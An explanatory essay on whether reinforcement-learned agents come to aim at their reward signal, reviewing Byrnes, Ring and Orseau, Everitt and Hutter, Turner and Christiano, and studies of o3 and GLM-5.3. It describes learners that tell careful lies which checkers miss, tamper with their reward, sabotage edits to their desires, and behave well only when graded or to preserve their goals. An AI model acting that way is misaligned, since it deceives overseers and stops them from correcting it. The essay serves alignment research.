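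Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, uses "behaviorist" for rewards that depend only on visible actions and the state of the world. He objects that the learner can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an assistant earns 1 for reporting that a task is finished, loses 5 if a checker finds that the report is false, and earns 0 for admitting failure. A clumsy false report, caught 30% of the time, earns 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 on average. A careful one, caught 2% of the time, earns 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. Training therefore reinforces careful lies while discouraging clumsy ones. Byrnes expects a capable learner trained this way to cooperate only while it is watched.

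The arithmetic does not fully support the conclusion. Honesty would earn more if the checker caught half of the careful lies, and a learner that never tried a careful lie would never be rewarded for one. Byrnes's argument depends on capable systems eventually finding misbehaviour that the reward misses. Curiosity rewards are an exception to his criticism because they depend on the learner's predictions, but they do not address honesty.

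People seem to have rewards that depend on beliefs about others. For example, it is distressing to learn that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away and nobody would notice indifference. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, uses a simpler example to explain how such a reward could develop. Evolution can build a detector that makes the sight of a large spider unpleasant, but if only the sight counted, a person could end the unpleasantness by closing their eyes. Evolution cannot build a detector for the belief that a spider is behind the sofa, because that belief depends on concepts each person has to learn.

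Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to predict its own inborn reactions. When a spider is in view, a detector fires and a predictor learns which thoughts accompany the reaction. The thought of a hidden spider resembles those thoughts, so it also activates the predictor, which then triggers a real penalty. In this theory, people learn sympathy in much the same way, because the predictor learns from encounters with people and then responds to thoughts of people who are absent.

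Such a predictor resembles a probe: it reads activity in a network and learns from outside labels, here from inborn reactions instead of Gemini. Byrnes also thinks that it stops learning when nobody is present, which would be a partial version of freezing the scorer. If it kept learning, a person could gradually unlearn sympathy for absent friends, since no inborn reaction would confirm the prediction.

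An essay in the magazine Asterisk calls these predictors "Thought Assessors" and reviews the evidence for them. The closest parallel is in young songbirds, which memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times, while their dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. The brain can therefore compute a reward from something it has learned. But the essay says the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated, and the songbird evidence does not show that human sympathy works in the same way.

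*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) agrees that simply rewarding a language model according to its activations is almost certainly a bad idea. The reward would change the parameters that produce the activations, so training could make the activations misleading. Byrnes believes that brains reduce this problem by learning beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs improve by predicting what happens, while rewards change how attractive a plan seems, so wanting a friend to be well does not directly change the evidence that the friend is ill.

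Byrnes points out several ways this could still fail. Suppose a learner has two deceptive plans, and the detector recognises only one of them. If the learner happens to try the other plan and it succeeds, the learner will repeat it, even though the reward did not create it. A plan that partly escapes the detector could also lead step by step to one that escapes completely. Byrnes considers the approach worth studying but accepts that it may not work at all.

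Human social drives are not very reliable either. A person can avoid the discomfort of sympathy by not thinking about whoever is suffering. People can also get a faint version of the pleasure of approval just by imagining that they are admired, and Byrnes suspects that many do this thousands of times a day.

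## Whether a learner comes to want the signal itself

A learner can come to exploit its reward in two ways. Training may strengthen whatever behaviour happened to raise the signal, which is enough to explain the inflated grades that Africa and Ting measured. Or the learner may represent the signal, predict what would raise it, and choose its actions accordingly. Only the second kind of learner wants its reward, in the sense that it plans to raise the signal, whether or not it feels anything. Both kinds can behave identically as long as doing the task is the only way to earn reward.

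### Two robots and a button

Imagine two office robots that have spent months collecting cans equally well. The first has strong routines for spotting cans, gripping them and dropping them in the bin. The second predicts how each plan will change the count on the bin's scale and picks the plan with the highest predicted count. One day a technician leaves a panel open, exposing a button that both robots know will add 100 to the count.

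| Situation | Robot with can-collecting routines | Robot that plans to raise the count |
|---|---|---|
| It sees the button for the first time | Drives past | Presses it |
| It has often bumped into the button during training | Presses it | Presses it |
| It then learns that the button is disconnected | Keeps pressing until training weakens the habit | Stops |
| It first sees the button after training has ended | Drives past, and never learns to press | Presses it |

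The second row shows why reward hacking alone doesn't reveal what a learner wants. After enough accidental presses, the first robot has a button-pressing routine as strong as its routines for cans. To tell the robots apart, an experimenter has to offer them a new way to raise the signal or change what they believe about an old one.

### The delusion box

The classic argument that a capable learner will take control of its signal is about planners like the second robot. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an idealised agent with a "delusion box", a program between the agent and the world that can alter everything the agent observes, including its reward, and that the agent can rewrite. The agent has unlimited computing power and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

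Suppose honest work earns 0.5 per step, while reprogramming the box takes five unrewarded steps, after which it shows a reward of 1 per step. With a discount of 0.99, honest work is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 and reprogramming is worth 0.99⁵ × 100 ≈ 95, so the agent reprograms the box. If people then had a 1% chance at each step of disabling the box for good, leaving the agent with no reward, the value of reprogramming would fall to about 48. The agent would then prefer honest work, unless it could stop people from interfering. Ring and Orseau similarly concluded that when an agent's own code can be damaged, an agent that maximises reward will, under reasonable conditions, behave exactly like one whose only task is to survive.

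They also considered agents with other goals, two of which resemble the intrinsic rewards used today. A prediction-seeking agent, which tries to predict its next observation, also uses the box, because it can make its observations trivially predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out hypotheses about the world, has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Rewarding confidence is closer to prediction-seeking, and rewarding learning progress is closer to knowledge-seeking.

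### Reward as evidence

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed a remedy called value reinforcement learning. Their agent treats the reward signal as evidence about a utility function, rather than as the quantity to maximise. The utility function specifies how good each outcome really is, and the agent tries to bring about outcomes that are good according to it.

This change is not enough. For example, a robot might be 80% sure its designers value a can in the bin and 10% sure they value a pressed button. It also knows that pressing the button will produce a reading of 1 whatever they value. If it takes every reading at face value, it expects to press the button, see a 1 and conclude that pressing buttons is good, so it gives pressing an expected utility of 1, compared with 0.8 for fetching a can.

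Everitt and Hutter's constraint blocks this reasoning by comparing two predictions of the reading, one from the agent's model of the world and one from its beliefs about what is good. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action might lead to:

| Action | Chance of a 1, from the model of the world | Chance of a 1, from beliefs about what is good | Allowed? |
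|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a can | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Press the button | 100% | 10% | No |

When the predictions agree, readings that would raise the agent's estimate of an outcome and readings that would lower it balance on average, so the agent can't expect to gain by manipulating its own evidence. The designer doesn't need to list the actions that count as wireheading, because the constraint refers only to the agent's beliefs.

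The guarantee depends on those beliefs. The true utility function has to be among the candidates the agent considers, and the agent has to know when a reading no longer depends on what is good. If it thought the button was a second scale, the two predictions might agree, and the constraint would then allow it to press the button. The agent must also keep the constraint in place. A language model trained in the usual way has no separate set of beliefs about utility for a designer to apply the constraint to.

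### Reward as a way of changing the learner

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, denies that ordinary training tends to produce agents like Ring and Orseau's. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), the central claim is that reward changes a policy and need not become the policy's aim. A common form of the update is

θ ← θ + α · A · ∇ log π(a | s),

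where θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the learning rate, A is the advantage, and the last term is the change in parameters that would make the action a more likely in state s. The reward affects only A, which sets the size and direction of the change. If the robot never presses the button, the 100 points never enter the formula, so the algorithm has no reason to favour pressing.

Turner describes a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot eventually learns that the button triggers training and considers pressing it. Doing so would train the robot to press the button more often, but its past training has strengthened its tendencies to deal with trash, not any tendency to seek training. The robot might even have a reason to leave the button alone, because it would put away less trash if it learned to press buttons.

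Turner argues that training can select policies for high reward without producing policies that aim at reward, just as evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. Selection also favours seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

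Mathematical proofs that some algorithms find the policy with the highest reward don't settle whether a learner will come to want the signal itself. These proofs generally assume that the learner tries every action often enough, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner accepts that an early accidental press of the reward button could start a habit, and recommends keeping the button away from the learner until the learner can foresee the effects of pressing it.

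The argument is narrower than its title suggests, because a note Turner added in 2023 limits it to policy-gradient methods without a model of the world. Turner concedes that Ring and Orseau's kind of agent would take over its reward, but denies that such agents resemble anything people are likely to train. The essay leaves open how pretraining on text affects the argument. This is an important gap, because a language model learns about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a concept of reward that the model already has.

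### When aiming at reward works better

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, objected in the comments that a policy that understands the world well will usually get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour policies that choose actions for their expected reward over time. Turner's example of the red object works only if reward and goal always coincide, which Christiano considers an extremely strong condition.

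For instance, the scale might fail to register 5 cans out of 100. A robot that aims to fill the bin earns 95, while one that aims to raise the count notices the failures, moves the cans around and earns 100. This small difference favours the second robot in training. But training could also teach the first robot a simple habit that avoids the failures, such as dropping cans in the middle of the scale, which requires no concept of reward.

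Which correction a policy learns probably depends on how varied its training is. A habit is enough for one scale, but a policy trained on thousands of tasks, each with its own faulty grader, would need either thousands of habits or one general strategy of working out what the grader checks. Turner acknowledges that broad training could strengthen thoughts about reward in this way, but points out that it would also strengthen a general tendency to do whatever task is at hand. Christiano's objection is strongest for language models, the case where it matters most, because they learn from very broad sets of tasks with imperfect graders.

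Christiano also doubts that people are good evidence for Turner's view. People do not aim solely at reward, but human brains may form their goals through many processes besides a search for rewarding behaviour. If so, we can infer little from human goals about a system trained mainly by such a search.

### A planner with learned desires

Some learners plan by design, so Turner's argument about policy gradients does not cover them. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an earlier essay by Byrnes, examines agents that learn a model of the world and a model of reward, then choose plans with high predicted reward. Byrnes argues that such an agent pursues whatever scores highly in its learned model, which may not be the reward signal itself.

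The agent can't use the true reward function to evaluate an imagined plan, so it has to judge plans by desires it formed from past rewards. Those rewards may fit several desires equally well. A robot that has received a reward of 1 for every can might have learned to favour either cans in the bin or a higher count. Its past rewards are consistent with both, but only the desire for a higher count would lead it to press the button.

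Byrnes distinguishes a strong wireheading drive, in which the agent cares only about reward, from a weak one, in which it prefers more reward if all else is equal. Byrnes expects the weak drive, which most people seem to have, because credit for a reward goes to many of the things the agent was thinking about at the time. The reward signal itself may receive little of that credit. If learning mostly credits what comes just before an unexpected reward, the signal arrives slightly too late to receive much.

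An older desire can also prevent a newer one from forming. A child learns that sweets are rewarding, and years later learns that certain neural signals accompany the same reward. Because the sweets already predict the reward, the thought of neural signals gains no appeal. In the dopamine experiments, a familiar cue blocked learning about a new one in the same way.

Blocking protects the agent only until it tries the shortcut. If the robot expects nothing from the button and receives 100, the prediction error is +100, and the next update could make pressing the button its strongest desire. A planner that foresees this may avoid the button for the same reason many people avoid addictive drugs. In a comment on Turner's essay, Byrnes argues that someone who wants raspberries to get eaten should stay away from drugs that would replace this desire with a craving, even if the drugs would be very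 rewarding.

The main disagreement is over what the agent does if it infers the button's effect without pressing it. If its reward model forecasts the signal, an accurate model will predict 100 for pressing, and the planner will press. The more accurate the forecast, the more the agent resembles Ring and Orseau's. If the model instead consists of learned values that change only after real rewards, the agent can predict that pressing the button will produce a signal of 100 and still assign pressing it a low value. Designers can build either kind of agent, so neither conclusion applies to all planners.

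An agent that tries to keep a reward button from changing its desires may also try to keep its developers from changing them. Byrnes expects that a planner will, by default, sabotage the process that edits its desires, because new desires would interfere with satisfying its current ones. Turner's essay includes a similar remark by Quintin Pope, who thinks an AI might seize the reward button to keep anyone from changing its values. In that case, the AI would control its reward signal without wanting reward.

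Byrnes suggests finding the concept of the reward signal in the agent's model of the world and fixing its appeal at neutral, but this requires interpretability tools that can find the right concept. Byrnes also advises against controlling a robot with a literal reward button, despite thinking the robot might never want the button.

### Signals a learner can raise by thinking

Turner advises keeping the reward button out of the learner's reach, which is harder when the reward is internal. A robot can be locked out of the room that holds the button, but a language model can always repeat itself or write a high grade. It can find these shortcuts through ordinary sampling, whether or not it wants the signal.

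Wanting the signal itself would matter more if training did not find the shortcut by chance. For example, a learner rewarded for learning progress could earn reward by forgetting what it knows and learning it again. A policy built from habits might never discover this, but a planner that represented the reward formula could work it out in advance, provided it had some way to damage its own model.

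It also matters whether the learner still pursues the signal after training ends. If it has only acquired habits, a developer can test for them and stop training when they appear, but a learner that wants the signal may use new methods to get it in situations the developer never tested.

A learner that wants an internal signal could nevertheless be less dangerous to others than one that wants an external signal. An agent that wants a high count on a scale has a reason to control the scale and the people who can reset it. But if an agent wants to be confident, it could satisfy itself by repeating one word, much as the rats with electrodes neglected food to get more current. It would be useless, but it might have little reason to interfere with anyone. It would still need to keep running, though, so Ring and Orseau's argument about survival would apply to it.

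Internal reward can stay tied to what happens in the world. Byrnes gives the example of a person who thinks of eating a salty cracker. A learned part of the brain predicts that the plan will provide salt, and the brainstem, sensing that the body is short of salt, rewards the thought before the person eats anything. Imagining crackers doesn't replace eating them, presumably because of two checks that imagination can't control: the body stays short of salt, and experience corrects the prediction if no salt arrives. A language model trained only on its own confidence has no equivalent of either check.

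### Do language models aim at the grader?

The best recent evidence comes from changing what models believe about their reward, as in the third row of the table of robots. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers are at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and related risks.

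The researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what the grader and another authority prefer. In one set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. They then trained one copy of a model on each set and compared the code that the copies wrote. They used training rather than stating the preferences in a prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test.

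The second authority is necessary because a model given only the grader's preference may infer that users share it, and might then follow it in order to help users. Giving the two conflicting preferences in the documents rules out this explanation. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

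They then tested copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
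| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds, which the researchers use for their coding tests because percentages are compressed near 0 and 100. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate comparison, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained to hack its rewards shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

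The late copy broke its promise about as often when it believed the grader rewarded task completion as it had before reading any documents. Most of the gap therefore came from the other copy, which became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests that such a model's good behaviour may depend on its beliefs about the grader, and would be a poor guide to what it does when nobody is grading.

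Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, altering the internal activity that represented the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The model was therefore using this representation, since altering one that only accompanied the behaviour would not have had these effects.

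These results contradict the strongest reading of Turner's essay, that policies never come to track reward. They are compatible with its more careful claim that policies don't automatically do so, since the early copy of o3 depended much less on its beliefs about the grader. They also fit Christiano's prediction that training will favour policies that aim at reward as models come to understand their situation.

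Still, the experiments do not show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately includes models that please the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to their goals. A model could also have learned to treat the grader as the authority on what a good answer is, without caring about the score it gives. None of these tests let the model set its reward directly, so they cannot show whether it would. The results also come mostly from programming tasks and from copies without safety training, and the trend varied between tests.

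### Models that reason about their own training

Models sometimes reason about graders in writing, but this reasoning can be hard to interpret. Apollo Research reports that o3 and newer models reasoned more about being tested or trained as reinforcement learning went on. OpenAI found that by the end of such training, the reasoning could be so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model could also recognise a safety test but misjudge what it rewarded, for instance by concluding that it should follow every instruction when it was meant to refuse dangerous ones.

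*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, Apollo Research, October 2026) reviews transcripts of standard tests of GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its output, even though the task did not mention training. In some cases it seemed to consider that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and to take this into account when deciding what to do.

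A model that wants reward would look for the action that scores highest, whereas GLM-5.3 considered how the score would change it. Its reasoning is closer to that of Byrnes's planner, which avoids a rewarding action because the action would change its desires. OpenAI has since reported similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. That model sometimes asked for its output to be left out of training. At other times it asked for an attempt to receive a negative reward, which a model pursuing only a high score would have no obvious reason to do.

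In the GLM-5.3 examples, the model appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals, by behaving well in training so that training doesn't change them. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning, in which case a model that learns to track the signal may be closer to learning to resist it.

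The transcripts show that the model can produce such reasoning unprompted, but not how often its actions depend on it. They come from tests of a finished model, so they do not show that GLM-5.3 ever influenced its own training. The written reasoning may also differ from what determined the action. An experiment like the one on o3 would be more informative. It would compare two copies of the model that hold opposite beliefs about whether developers will train on their output.

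Researchers also need to know which parts of training encourage these traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. None of the work on o3 or GLM-5.3 examined models trained only on their own confidence or agreement. Researchers could give two copies of such a model opposite beliefs about whether agreement earns reward, then check whether one copy starts to favour popular answers over ones it has reason to think are right.
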